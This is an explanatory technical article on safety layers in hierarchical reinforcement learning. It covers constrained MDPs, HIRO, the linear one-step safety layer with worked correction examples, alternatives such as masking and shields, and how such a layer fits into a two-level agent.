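# Safety layers in hierarchical reinforcement learning and the limits of what they guarantee

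## Two-level agents, costs and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that must respect limits while they pursue a task, such as a robot arm that must not strike a person. One of its methods is the safety layer, a component that checks each proposed action before execution and replaces it if it would probably break a limit. Hierarchical reinforcement learning usually deals with long tasks, such as crossing a building. It splits the agent into levels, one of which sets intermediate targets while another works out the movements that reach them. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) call the combination of the two fields largely unexplored.

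### States, actions, rewards and costs

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment (for a robot, perhaps its position, speed and sensor readings) and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a number, the reward. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual aim, which is to find the policy that maximises

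$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events in the environment and the policy, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process.

The simplest way to discourage dangerous behavior is to subtract from the reward. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used a standard test of this kind called Ant Gather, in which a simulated four-legged robot gains 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each bomb. A score of 3 may therefore mean three apples and no bombs, or eight apples and five bombs, and the agent has no reason to prefer the former. The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. Mestres, Gabbita and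 colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid robot to squat without dropping too low, and found that a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their own method, which uses an explicit limit. But the right size depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to pick it in advance. When they trained a drone to avoid obstacles, larger penalties made the training unstable.

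The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, keeps danger in a separate account. It adds one or more cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_m$, each of which assigns a number to every transition from one state to the next, and a limit $d_i$ for each. A policy is feasible if, for every $i$,

$$J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \le d_i.$$

The agent then looks only among the feasible policies for the one with the highest reward, so no number of apples can offset an extra bomb.

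### One limit per episode or one per step

The inequality above is a cumulative constraint, which limits the total cost of an episode, on average over episodes. Some dangers have this form. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car, whose total energy use before the next charging station must stay below what the battery holds, however that use is spread over the trip.

Other dangers do not add up in this way. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. One release in the wrong place ruins the task, and good conduct before and after does not make up for it. They write the corresponding state-wise constraint (many authors say "instantaneous") as

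$$C_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w_i \quad \text{for every transition the policy can produce.}$$

This formula contains no sum or average. An agent can meet either kind of constraint without meeting the other. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting. The state-wise limit is 0.5 and the cumulative limit is 2.

| Behaviour | Highest cost in a step | Average total cost | State-wise limit (0.5) | Cumulative limit (2) |
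|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at cost 1, nine at cost 0 | 1 | 1 | broken | met |
| Every step at cost 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | met | broken |
| Nine episodes in ten at cost 0 throughout, the tenth at cost 1 in every step | 1 | 1 | broken | met |

In the last row, the average covers episodes as well as steps. The policy is still feasible even though one episode in ten has the worst possible total, five times the limit.

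*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of an optimal policy that meets a limit on average damage but exceeds that limit in many episodes. An agent can move left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or move right and stop. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right in every episode. If damage must only average 5 or less, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies earn 5 on average, but the 5/6 probability implies that the second causes more than 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes and more than 10 in about 13 percent.

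In some cases, one kind of constraint implies the other or can be rewritten as the other. If costs are never negative and the cumulative limit is zero, a policy can satisfy it only by having zero cost at practically every step. A state-wise limit also implies a cumulative one when it is tight enough, since ten steps at no more than 0.2 cannot total more than 2. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a cumulative limit that must hold in every episode, and not just on average, can be rewritten as a state-wise limit equal to the budget remaining at each step. In the second row of the table, the agent starts with a budget of 2 and uses 0.4 per step, so the budget is empty after five steps and the sixth breaks the limit. The agent therefore has to keep track of how much of the budget it has already used.

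State-wise constraints are harder to learn under because they must hold for every random outcome. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that designers often enforce them from outside the policy with a safety filter, another name for a safety layer. Even a state-wise constraint covers only the present step, so a car at full speed one metre from a wall still satisfies a constraint on collisions.

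### A high-level policy that sets subgoals and a low-level policy that acts

Goal-conditioned hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent into two policies. The high-level policy receives the state every $k$ steps and outputs a subgoal, usually a position or some other target state. The low-level policy, the only one that acts directly on the environment, chooses an action at every step based on the state and the current subgoal.

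HIRO, the design that Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2018, remains a standard reference for this arrangement. Its subgoal $g_t$ is a desired change in the state. If the robot stands at position 2 and the subgoal is +5, the target is position 7; once the robot has moved to 3, a fixed rule reduces the subgoal to +4 so that the target stays where it was. The two policies learn from different signals. The low-level policy receives an intrinsic reward, one that the agent generates for itself and that has nothing to do with the task:

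$$r^{\text{low}}_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert,$$

the negative distance between the target and the state it actually reached. The high-level policy receives the task reward, summed over the $k$ steps during which its subgoal was in force. From its point of view a single "action" is the choice of a subgoal and a single "step" is everything that happens before the next choice.

Training both levels at once makes old records unreliable for training the high-level policy, because the low-level policy keeps changing. A subgoal that once made the agent stumble may now make it walk cleanly. HIRO corrects for this by relabeling the subgoals in the records. For each stored stretch of $k$ steps, it considers ten candidates (the original subgoal, the change in state that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change) and keeps the one under which the current low-level policy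 would be most likely to take the recorded actions.

HIRO's results were strong for their time. In the Ant Push task, a movable block stands between the four-legged robot and its target. If the robot heads straight for the target, it jams the block in its own path, so it has to walk around and push the block aside. HIRO succeeded in 92 percent of attempts at this task, 99 percent in a maze, and 66 percent in a task that required pushing a block into a chasm to serve as a bridge. A single policy without the hierarchy made almost no progress.

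A single policy that decides at every step can in principle be optimal in any Markov decision process, so the hierarchy adds nothing that a flat agent could not represent. The intuitive explanation for why the split helps so much is that it shortens the task. With $k = 10$, an episode of 500 steps becomes 50 decisions, and credit for a distant reward has to pass back through fewer steps. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) ran experiments to find the cause in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained a flat agent partly on experience that a hierarchical agent had collected (30 percent of each batch) and let it learn from rewards summed over three steps. It came close to the hierarchical agent in all four tasks, with a slight shortfall in the maze. The same kind of agent made no progress without the borrowed experience. They also built two flat agents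 that explored in long, consistent stretches, for instance by heading for random targets for a while, and each matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks.

Most of the benefit, then, came from better exploration. A robot that chooses destinations at random travels much further than one that moves its joints at random. The authors limit this conclusion to the designs and tasks they tried, and a hierarchy may well have other uses, such as transferring skills between tasks. If the conclusion holds more widely, it is a concern for safety, because two-level agents are better at exploration, which Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez single out as conflicting with safety.

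Neither of HIRO's two training signals includes cost. If a subgoal is on the far side of a wet floor, the low-level policy is rewarded for crossing it, because the straight line reduces the distance fastest. The high-level policy learns to avoid such subgoals only if slipping happens to lower the task reward. Gorbov and colleagues therefore say that HIRO and related methods have no safety guarantees of their own, and instead assume safe subgoals or depend on carefully designed rewards. To place a two-level agent in a CMDP, Gorbov and colleagues add up the cost of all low-level steps under all subgoals in an episode and require the expected total to stay within a single limit $d$. This limit applies to the two policies jointly and does not specify how much each should do to avoid cost.

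### Four meanings of "guarantee"

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use the word "guarantee" for at least four different promises. The most demanding is that no violation occurs during training, so every intermediate policy, including the earliest, must satisfy the constraint. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to attempt this, both of which make exploration cautious. Either the designer knows enough about the environment to define a safe set of behaviour in advance, or the agent starts from a policy known to be safe and expands its range of behaviour only when the data justify it.

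A weaker guarantee is that the agent violates no constraints after training. This may be enough if all the training takes place in a simulator, but it is of little use for a robot that learns on the factory floor.

A designer may also promise only that the probability of a violation stays below a stated figure. In the form that Mestres and colleagues use, the state must remain inside a safe set $\mathcal{C}$ for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$:

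$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \in \mathcal{C} \text{ for all } t\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The last of the four promises is that a limit holds in expectation, as in the ordinary CMDP. It is often the easiest to work with, and it can also be used to enforce the probabilistic promise. The chance of at least one unsafe step in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that number at or below $\delta$ satisfies the probabilistic constraint. For a robot that acts 500 times per episode, with $\delta$ at 5 percent, this allows an average of one unsafe step in ten thousand. This cumulative constraint is stricter than the probabilistic one. A robot that becomes unsafe in one episode in a hundred, and then stays unsafe for ten steps, has a 1 percent chance of violation, but its expected count of 0.1 exceeds the limit of 0.05. Mestres and colleagues still trained with the cumulative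 constraint, because using the probabilistic one directly tended to stall learning.

These guarantees can be combined, since some concern when the constraint holds and others how firmly it holds. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, add a level at which the system merely encourages the constraint, which is common in practice but guarantees nothing. Lagrangian methods penalise the cost with an automatically adjusted weight, aiming to keep the expected cost within a limit, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the policy may violate the constraint while the weight is still adjusting. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that an idealised update both improves the reward and respects the limits, but the algorithm they ran approximates that update and satisfies the constraints approximately.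 Wachi and colleagues list this algorithm, along with most methods that are based on expected cumulative cost and learn by direct interaction, as having no safety guarantee during or after training.

All four guarantees are conditional. The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists each guarantee with the assumption it needs. One method requires known equations of motion, another a vehicle that moves like an idealised bicycle, and an early safety layer requires linear cost functions. Such conditions can be very hard to meet, as the proof by Mestres and colleagues shows. They bound how far the policy can exceed its expected limit throughout training, with high probability, provided that each update draws on enough episodes. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, 1,000 updates and a tolerated sampling error of 0.1, with the other bounds in their formula set to 1, 99 percent confidence over the whole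 of training requires roughly half a billion episodes per update. Mestres and colleagues state that their experiments did not meet this condition or the one on the size of the updates, and that they have no tight figures for the bias in their estimates. Their robots stayed within the limits more reliably than the theory would suggest, but this is an experimental finding about two machines, which the proof does not cover.

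## How a safety layer replaces a risky action

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) introduced the safety layer that requires linear cost functions in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. They had in mind physical plants such as a data centre's cooling system, where temperatures and pressures must stay below set values from the first day of an agent's control. Operators usually have logs from such a plant, but they can rarely write down the rule by which people and old software chose the logged actions. Many safe learning methods need that rule to estimate the long-run effects of a new policy. Dalal and colleagues use only single steps from the logs, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed.

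An earlier paper, *OptLayer* (2017), describes a layer that corrects a robot arm's actions just before execution by outputting the closest action that satisfies all safety constraints. But an expert had to write those constraints by hand, and an iterative solver had to run at every step. Dalal and colleagues learned the constraints from data and replaced the solver with a short formula.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for safe learning algorithms, calls a policy with a safety layer "hierarchical", although such an agent sets no subgoals and has only one level in the sense used in HIRO.

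### A linear model of the next cost

Each limit applies to a safety signal $\bar c(s)$, a quantity that a sensor can read in the current state, such as a temperature. The cost model predicts what the signal will be after the next action:

$$c(s,a) \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

A small neural network computes the vector $g(s)$ from the state. For each component of the action, the vector has an entry that gives the predicted change in the signal per unit of that component. If the entry for fan speed is −2, one extra unit of fan speed lowers the predicted temperature by two degrees. The prediction is linear in the action, but the slope can vary with the state.

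The formula has no term for change that happens regardless of the action, so when the action is zero, it predicts that the signal will stay the same, even for a vehicle coasting toward a wall.

Training is an ordinary least-squares fit. Over a set $D$ of logged steps $(s, a, s')$, it looks for the network weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{(s,a,s') \in D} \Big(\bar c(s') - \bar c(s) - g(s;w)^\top a\Big)^2.$$

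Dalal and colleagues generated $D$ for each of their tasks by running 1,000 episodes of random actions from random starting positions. A network with one hidden layer of ten units was enough. When they instead drew one random action per episode and held it throughout, the network's predictions became more accurate, but the safety layer built on them worked less well. Training the model further while the agent learned did not help in their tasks. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for research on self-driving cars, nevertheless trains the model and the agent together, because a policy that is still learning can reach states unlike those in the original data.

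Dalal and colleagues had first tried a more flexible network that took both the state and the action as input. It also corrected unsafe actions, but it needed a numerical search at every step to find the correction, which the linear model avoids. The search was slow and sensitive to its step size, could stop at a solution that was only locally best, and needed a hand-tuned penalty weight for every constraint.

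### The nearest action within the limit

The policy proposes an action $a$, and the layer looks for the closest action $a^*$ whose predicted costs respect all the limits $C_i$:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a'} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a' - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a' \le C_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under linear limits. Each limit divides the space of actions along a flat boundary and permits only the actions on one side.

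With a single limit, the solution follows from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which identify the optimum of a problem of this kind. They introduce a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ for the limit. The first condition sets the derivative of the distance plus $\lambda$ times the constraint to zero, so $a^* - a + \lambda g = 0$, or

$$a^* = a - \lambda g.$$

The second condition is $\lambda\,(\bar c + g^\top a^* - C) = 0$. Either $\lambda$ is zero and the action passes unchanged, or the corrected action lies exactly on the limit. In the latter case, substituting $a - \lambda g$ for $a^*$ gives $\bar c + g^\top a - \lambda\, g^\top g = C$, which is easy to solve for $\lambda$. One expression covers both cases:

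$$\lambda = \left[\frac{g^\top a + \bar c - C}{g^\top g}\right]^+,$$

where $[x]^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise.

Suppose the policy proposes $a = (1.0, 0.5)$ in a state where $g = (0.4, 0.2)$, the signal is 0.7 and the limit is 1.0. The action would add $0.4 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, so the predicted signal is 1.2, which is 0.2 over the limit. Since $g^\top g = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2$, the multiplier is $0.2 / 0.2 = 1$. The layer subtracts $1 \times g$ from the proposed action and executes $(0.6, 0.3)$, whose predicted signal is $0.7 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 1.0$.

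In this example the proposed action points the same way as $g$, so the correction only shrinks it. The proposal $(0.5, 1.5)$ also has a predicted cost of 1.2, but the layer changes its direction as well, replacing it with $(0.1, 1.3)$. The correction always points opposite to $g$, because the predicted cost falls fastest in that direction. Its length is the excess cost divided by the length of $g$, so it grows where the action has little influence on the signal. If $g$ were ten times smaller and the excess were still 0.2, the layer would replace $(1.0, 0.5)$ with $(-3, -1.5)$. The quadratic program contains no motor limits, though in two of the tasks that Dalal and colleagues tested, the controls accept only values between −1 and 1.

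### When two limits bind or no action passes

The formula is exact only if some action satisfies all the limits and at most one limit is active, meaning that it shapes the corrected action. Dalal and colleagues also assume that actions have short-term effects, so that adjusting one action, or a few in a row, is enough to stay safe. They concede that this assumption fails in some Markov decision processes, but consider it reasonable for heating, cooling and motor-driven movement if the limits leave some slack. Zhao and colleagues think that the linear model and the flat boundary between safe and unsafe actions do not fit most real systems.

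The formula can fail when there are two limits. Suppose a robot is driving into a corner, and the two components of its action are its speeds toward the two walls, limited to 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. The policy proposes $(1, 1)$. With $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (0, 1)$, the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.6. The formula uses only the larger one and returns $(1, 0.4)$, so the speed toward the first wall is still twice its limit. The correct action is $(0.5, 0.4)$.

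Dalal and colleagues argue that a moving object usually has one nearest obstacle, and corners caused no trouble in their tests. For other systems, they suggest learning a single model of the smaller of two distances, though they tried this only in their simplest task. *SafeRL-Kit* likewise uses one combined cost. They also suggest solving the program for every combination of limits that might be active and keeping the best solution that satisfies all the limits.

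*CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, using its known equations of motion instead of a learned cost model. The drone has four limits on its tilt and a fifth that forces its tilt error and rotation to die down. Its action has three torque components, so at most three independent limits can be active at once. That leaves 26 combinations, few enough to check in thousands of parallel simulations. If none of them works, the layer executes the policy's original action and only keeps the motors within their physical range, so the drone is unprotected in the states where the limits conflict.

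Cesareo and colleagues report that this never happened. But when they started the drone far from its planned path, it rolled as far as 99.9 degrees, past the limit of 60. Their program does not limit torque, so its solution can require more torque than the motors can deliver, which may explain the excessive roll.

Limits can also contradict each other outright, for instance when one vehicle behind and another ahead require a speed of at least 0.3 and at most 0.1. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, met this problem when they applied the safety layer to three simulated agents that must not collide. They let the program exceed each limit by an amount $\epsilon_j$, called slack, at a price $\rho$ per unit:

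$$\min_{a',\,\epsilon}\ \lVert a' - a \rVert^2 + \rho \sum_j \epsilon_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c_j(s) + g_j(s)^\top a' \le C_j + \epsilon_j, \quad \epsilon_j \ge 0.$$

This program always has a solution. If the penalty weight $\rho$ is large enough, it gives the same solution as the original program whenever the original has one. In the worked example, any $\rho$ above 2 yields $(0.6, 0.3)$, while $\rho = 1$ yields $(0.8, 0.4)$ and a predicted cost of 1.1. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues set $\rho$ to 1,000.

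Under normal conditions, neither version of the layer allowed any collisions. In harder versions of the task, the agents either were pushed at random after every step or started in unsafe positions. The table gives the average number of collisions over a training run of 8,000 episodes.

| Condition | No safety layer | Layer without slack | Layer with slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pushes | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |
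| Unsafe starting positions | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |

Without slack, the program reached states with no solution in 56.7 percent of episodes with random pushes and 20.9 percent of episodes with unsafe starts, and the layer then could not correct the action. However, from unsafe starts, agents with slack earned a lower reward in training (−136) than those without slack (−84) or without any layer (−94). *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes programs with slack as a hybrid that enforces the limits strictly when possible and otherwise penalises the violation.

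### The experiments of 2018

Dalal and colleagues tested their layer on four small tasks in a physics simulator. In two, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that chases a moving target, along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it controls the thrust of a spaceship that must reach a fixed target, in a corridor or in a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ends as soon as the ball leaves its region or the bow of the ship touches a wall. The layer uses slightly tighter limits than the real ones, so that it can react before inertia carries the object across them. For the ship, the margin is 0.05 in a corridor of width 1.

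Dalal and colleagues used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm in which one network outputs an action and another estimates its long-term reward. They ran it either alone, with the safety layer, or with a penalty for coming close to the boundary. They tried six widths for the penalised zone and kept the best one for each task.

Dalal and colleagues counted no violations with the layer in any of the four tasks, for any of the ten random seeds. They plot the other counts as curves and give no totals, but report that a significant share of episodes ended in a violation without the layer, and that no penalty zone brought the count to zero. The counts cover evaluation episodes and leave out the 1,000 pretraining episodes, in which the agent acted at random until it broke a constraint or ran out of time. In a real plant, they point out, a conservative backup controller would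 have to step in at such moments.

The layer also helped the agent to learn. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer found a good policy, and the penalty made the results worse. A collision ends the episode, so a ship that keeps hitting walls seldom reaches the target, which is the only source of reward. The layer's advantage therefore depends partly on the design of the tasks, which also place the target well away from danger.

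### Other ways to substitute an action

Instead of substituting the nearest safe action, the designer can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, which is known as masking. This suits an agent with a short list of actions. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unsafe. Masking sets the first to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Every action on the list has to be checked, so the method can't be applied directly to continuous actions, which can't be listed. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a continuous version that rescales the full range of actions to fit a smaller safe range. It requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre, and its results on a simulated drone were mixed.

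Another method for short lists, which Krasowski and colleagues describe as an early design, has the agent rank several actions and a shield execute the highest-ranked safe one, or a random safe action if every ranked action is unsafe. This kind of shield comes from formal verification, where engineers derive the check from a model of the system and a written specification. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews this approach, which aims at provable safety.

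The agent can also sample actions from its policy until a cost critic accepts one, as in Conservative Safety Critics, a method described by Zhao and colleagues. This needs no formula and no assumption about the shape of the safe set, but it takes time, and Zhao and colleagues warn that it may lower the reward. If only one percent of the policy's probability lies on acceptable actions, the agent needs a hundred samples on average. Resampling doesn't work with a deterministic policy such as DDPG's, because it would return the same rejected action every time.

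A fallback policy avoids the search. In Recovery RL, also covered in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, a second policy trained to reduce risk takes over whenever a cost critic classifies the proposed action as unsafe. This option is practical when time is short because the designer needs only one safe response per state. But the response may be unrelated to the agent's goal, and the fallback is never triggered if the critic misses a danger.

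Krasowski and colleagues compared projection to the nearest safe action, replacement by a random safe action, and masking. They tested each method on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. They knew the equations of motion and computed a control-invariant set, a region in which some allowed action always keeps the system inside. All three methods therefore prevented every violation. Replacement by a random safe action earned the most reward on average and needed the fewest interventions.

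With projection, small rounding errors could leave the optimization problem without a solution. The corrected actions also lay on the edge of the safe set, which often left few safe actions for the next step, and several unsafe proposals in a row could leave nearly none. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable set of constraints. However, their evidence comes from two small balancing tasks, and a random replacement action may do more harm to a robot halfway through a long errand.

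### Training when the layer changes the action

In a substitution, the policy proposes one action and the environment responds to another, but the training record holds only one action. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record the step, which determine what the agent learns from it. The table applies them to the worked example, assuming that the executed action earned a reward of 2 and that the penalty for an intervention is 0.5.

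| Kind of record | Action in the record | Reward in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | (1.0, 0.5), as proposed | 2 |
| Adaption penalty | (1.0, 0.5), as proposed | 1.5 |
| Safe action | (0.6, 0.3), as executed | 2 |
| Both | one record of each of the last two kinds | 1.5 and 2 |

The proposal $(1.4, 0.7)$ has a predicted cost of 1.4 and a multiplier of 2, so the layer also replaces it with $(0.6, 0.3)$. With naive records, the agent receives the same reward for this proposal, the milder one, and the safe action itself, so it has no reason to prefer any of the three. A penalty on unsafe proposals gives it a reason to prefer the safe action. If the penalty grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions, the agent also has a reason to prefer the milder unsafe proposal, which is 0.45 from the executed action, to the other, which is 0.89 away.

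With a random replacement, the agent in effect learns in a different environment. If the replacement policy $\pi_r$ picks a safe action $\tilde a$ with probability $\pi_r(\tilde a|s)$, the expected reward becomes

$$r_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ passes the check,} \\ \sum_{\tilde a} \pi_r(\tilde a|s)\, r(s,\tilde a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The second line does not depend on $a$, so all rejected actions look equally good. Zhao and colleagues argue more generally that safety layers distort the reward signal in ways that are hard to analyse, which makes it difficult for the underlying policy to improve.

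Recording the executed action correctly links each action to its effect, but it suits only some learning algorithms. Off-policy algorithms such as DDPG can learn from actions that another policy chose. On-policy algorithms assume that the current policy produced the data, and a replaced action breaks that assumption. Krasowski and colleagues found in their drone experiments that recording the executed action helped with projection and hurt with random replacement. They suggest that random replacement changes the action more than projection does, so the current policy would have been less likely to choose the new action.

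With both projection and replacement, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and on average the agents outperformed those trained without any safety check. Krasowski and colleagues used a constant penalty and caution that other tasks may need more careful tuning, or that the agent may exploit the penalty. When training on a real robot, the earlier *OptLayer* executes only the corrected actions but records the original ones and how much they broke the constraints, which is the information such a penalty needs.

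In the formula of Dalal and colleagues, the correction is differentiable almost everywhere, so the learning algorithm can also account for it when updating the policy. According to theoretical work by Gros and colleagues, cited by Krasowski and colleagues, methods that adjust the policy directly should account for the correction to keep learning stable, while methods that learn the value of each action can use naive records unchanged. Krasowski and colleagues consider it unclear whether the adjustment is necessary in practice or whether a penalty is enough.

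The order of correction and exploration also matters. Learners such as DDPG explore by adding random noise to their actions. The published algorithm of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues adds this noise after correcting the action, so the action that reaches the environment differs slightly from the one that passed the check.

An agent may learn to do without the corrections. Dalal and colleagues observed that their spaceship needed fewer of them as training went on, because the policy gradually learned to make the manoeuvres that the layer had used to steer it away from the walls. Cesareo and colleagues switched the layer off after training. Their drone strayed from its training path by 6.7 centimetres on average, compared with 15.7 for a drone trained without the layer. They present this as evidence that the policy has learned safe behaviour, but for the test with the layer off they report only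 tracking error and reward, not how often the drone exceeded its tilt limits.

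## A safety layer inside a two-level agent

Only the low-level policy of a two-level agent acts directly on the environment, so a safety layer that checks actions belongs between that policy and the environment. *Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller da Roza, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) proposed an agent of this kind, which was tested in simulation. *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann, 2023) described the same idea as a separation of planning from control, in which the lower level handles the constraints.

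In the 2023 agent that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe, the low-level policy earns an intrinsic reward for pursuing subgoals, as in HIRO. A safety layer uses a learned one-step cost model to replace the low-level policy's risky actions. The high-level policy learns to choose subgoals that bring a high task reward and few interventions from the safety layer.

Both papers start from the problem that a flat agent can perform worse when it has to respect safety constraints. In the 2022 simulations, the two-level agent stayed in a safe region and maintained its performance better than a flat agent with constraints. The 2023 paper reports the same advantage in scenarios where the flat agent performed worse as it tried to prioritize safety.

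One plausible explanation is that a safety layer can stop a robot but can't plan a detour. If the target lies straight behind a wall, a flat policy heads for the wall, and the nearest safe action is to stand still. To get past, the policy has to discover a long series of moves that at first bring the robot no closer to the target. A high-level policy can make a single decision to set the end of the wall as the next subgoal. Another plausible explanation is better exploration, which Nachum and colleagues found to be the main benefit of hierarchies in general. Testing a flat agent that explores in long, consistent stretches behind the same safety layer would help to tell the two explanations apart.

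Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call the work on safe hierarchical learning quite limited and describe two other ways to divide the task between the levels. In HiSaRL, the high-level policy plans a safe path, and the low-level policy maintains safety along the way with a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far the system is from its desired state. In HPRL, an approach to automated driving, a structured program replaces the high-level policy and calls on separately trained manoeuvres, such as a left turn. The program contains the safety rules, and formal verification checks them. In the design of Schmoeller da Roza and colleagues, the high-level policy has to learn from the safety layer's interventions which subgoals cause trouble. The design does not require a safe path or safety rules at the upper level.

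### One subgoal interval, step by step

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor and can move up to one metre per step. A trolley blocks the corridor at 4 metres, and the robot must stay at least half a metre away from it. The high-level policy chooses a new subgoal every five steps. When the robot is at position 0, the policy chooses +5, which puts the target at 5 metres. That position is safe because it is a metre past the trolley, but the robot can't get there.

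The table shows what the robot does during the interval, assuming HIRO's intrinsic reward (the negative distance to the target after each step) and a safety layer that picks the nearest safe move.

| Step | Start (m) | Proposed move | Executed move | End (m) | Intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
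| 5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |

The layer intervenes in steps 4 and 5. The low-level policy then learns from five records, one per step, each with the position, the remaining subgoal, a move and the intrinsic reward. The records include neither the task reward nor the number of interventions. At 3.5 metres, every forward move leaves the robot where it is and every backward move lowers its intrinsic reward, so training does not discourage the policy from proposing moves toward the trolley. The designer can change this by also penalising the low-level policy for unsafe proposals, as Krasowski and colleagues did with flat agents.

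The high-level policy receives one record for the whole interval, with the starting position, the subgoal, the final position and a single reward. The simplest reward that combines its two aims is

$$R^{\text{high}}_t = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} r_{t+i} - \beta\, n_t,$$

where $r$ is the task reward at each step, $n_t$ is the number of interventions during the interval and $\beta$ is the price of each one. If the task pays 1 for every metre gained and $\beta$ is 0.5, the subgoal +5 earns $3.5 - 0.5 \times 2 = 2.5$.

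With the subgoal +3.5, the low-level policy would have made moves of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The robot would have ended up in the same place without any interventions, for a reward of 3.5. Without the penalty, the two subgoals earn the same reward. With it, +3.5 earns more, and that subgoal keeps the robot away from the trolley even if the layer fails.

### Subgoals that the low-level policy cannot reach

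A two-level agent can easily run into the problem in the corridor, because a subgoal may be in a safe place but out of reach. Gorbov and colleagues saw this when they trained a high-level policy to prefer subgoals that a cost model rated as safe. The policy could learn to place subgoals in safe regions behind an obstacle, so the low-level policy had to find its own way around. They concluded that rating subgoals with the cost model alone was not enough.

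A safety layer prevents the collision in such a case, but it doesn't make the subgoal easier to reach. To get around an obstacle, the robot may have to move away from the target first and receive a lower intrinsic reward for several steps. If the detour takes longer than $k$ steps, a new subgoal replaces the old one before the detour raises the reward. Training therefore does little to reinforce the detour, and the robot may spend the rest of the interval at the edge of the permitted region.

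The high-level policy can respond only if its inputs show that its subgoal failed. The final position is only a hint, since a robot that stops 1.5 metres short may have met an obstacle or may just be slow. *OASIS* (2026), a navigation system for mobile robots, gives its high-level policy more information. That policy is also learned, and each subgoal it chooses lasts for up to $K$ steps. The lower level is a controller that plans with a model of the robot's motion and includes the safety constraints in its calculations. At each decision, the high-level policy receives the outcome of the controller's previous optimisation interval, along with the robot's speed, the location of the final goal and information on nearby obstacles. It can therefore learn to respond differently after a failed attempt, even from the same position.

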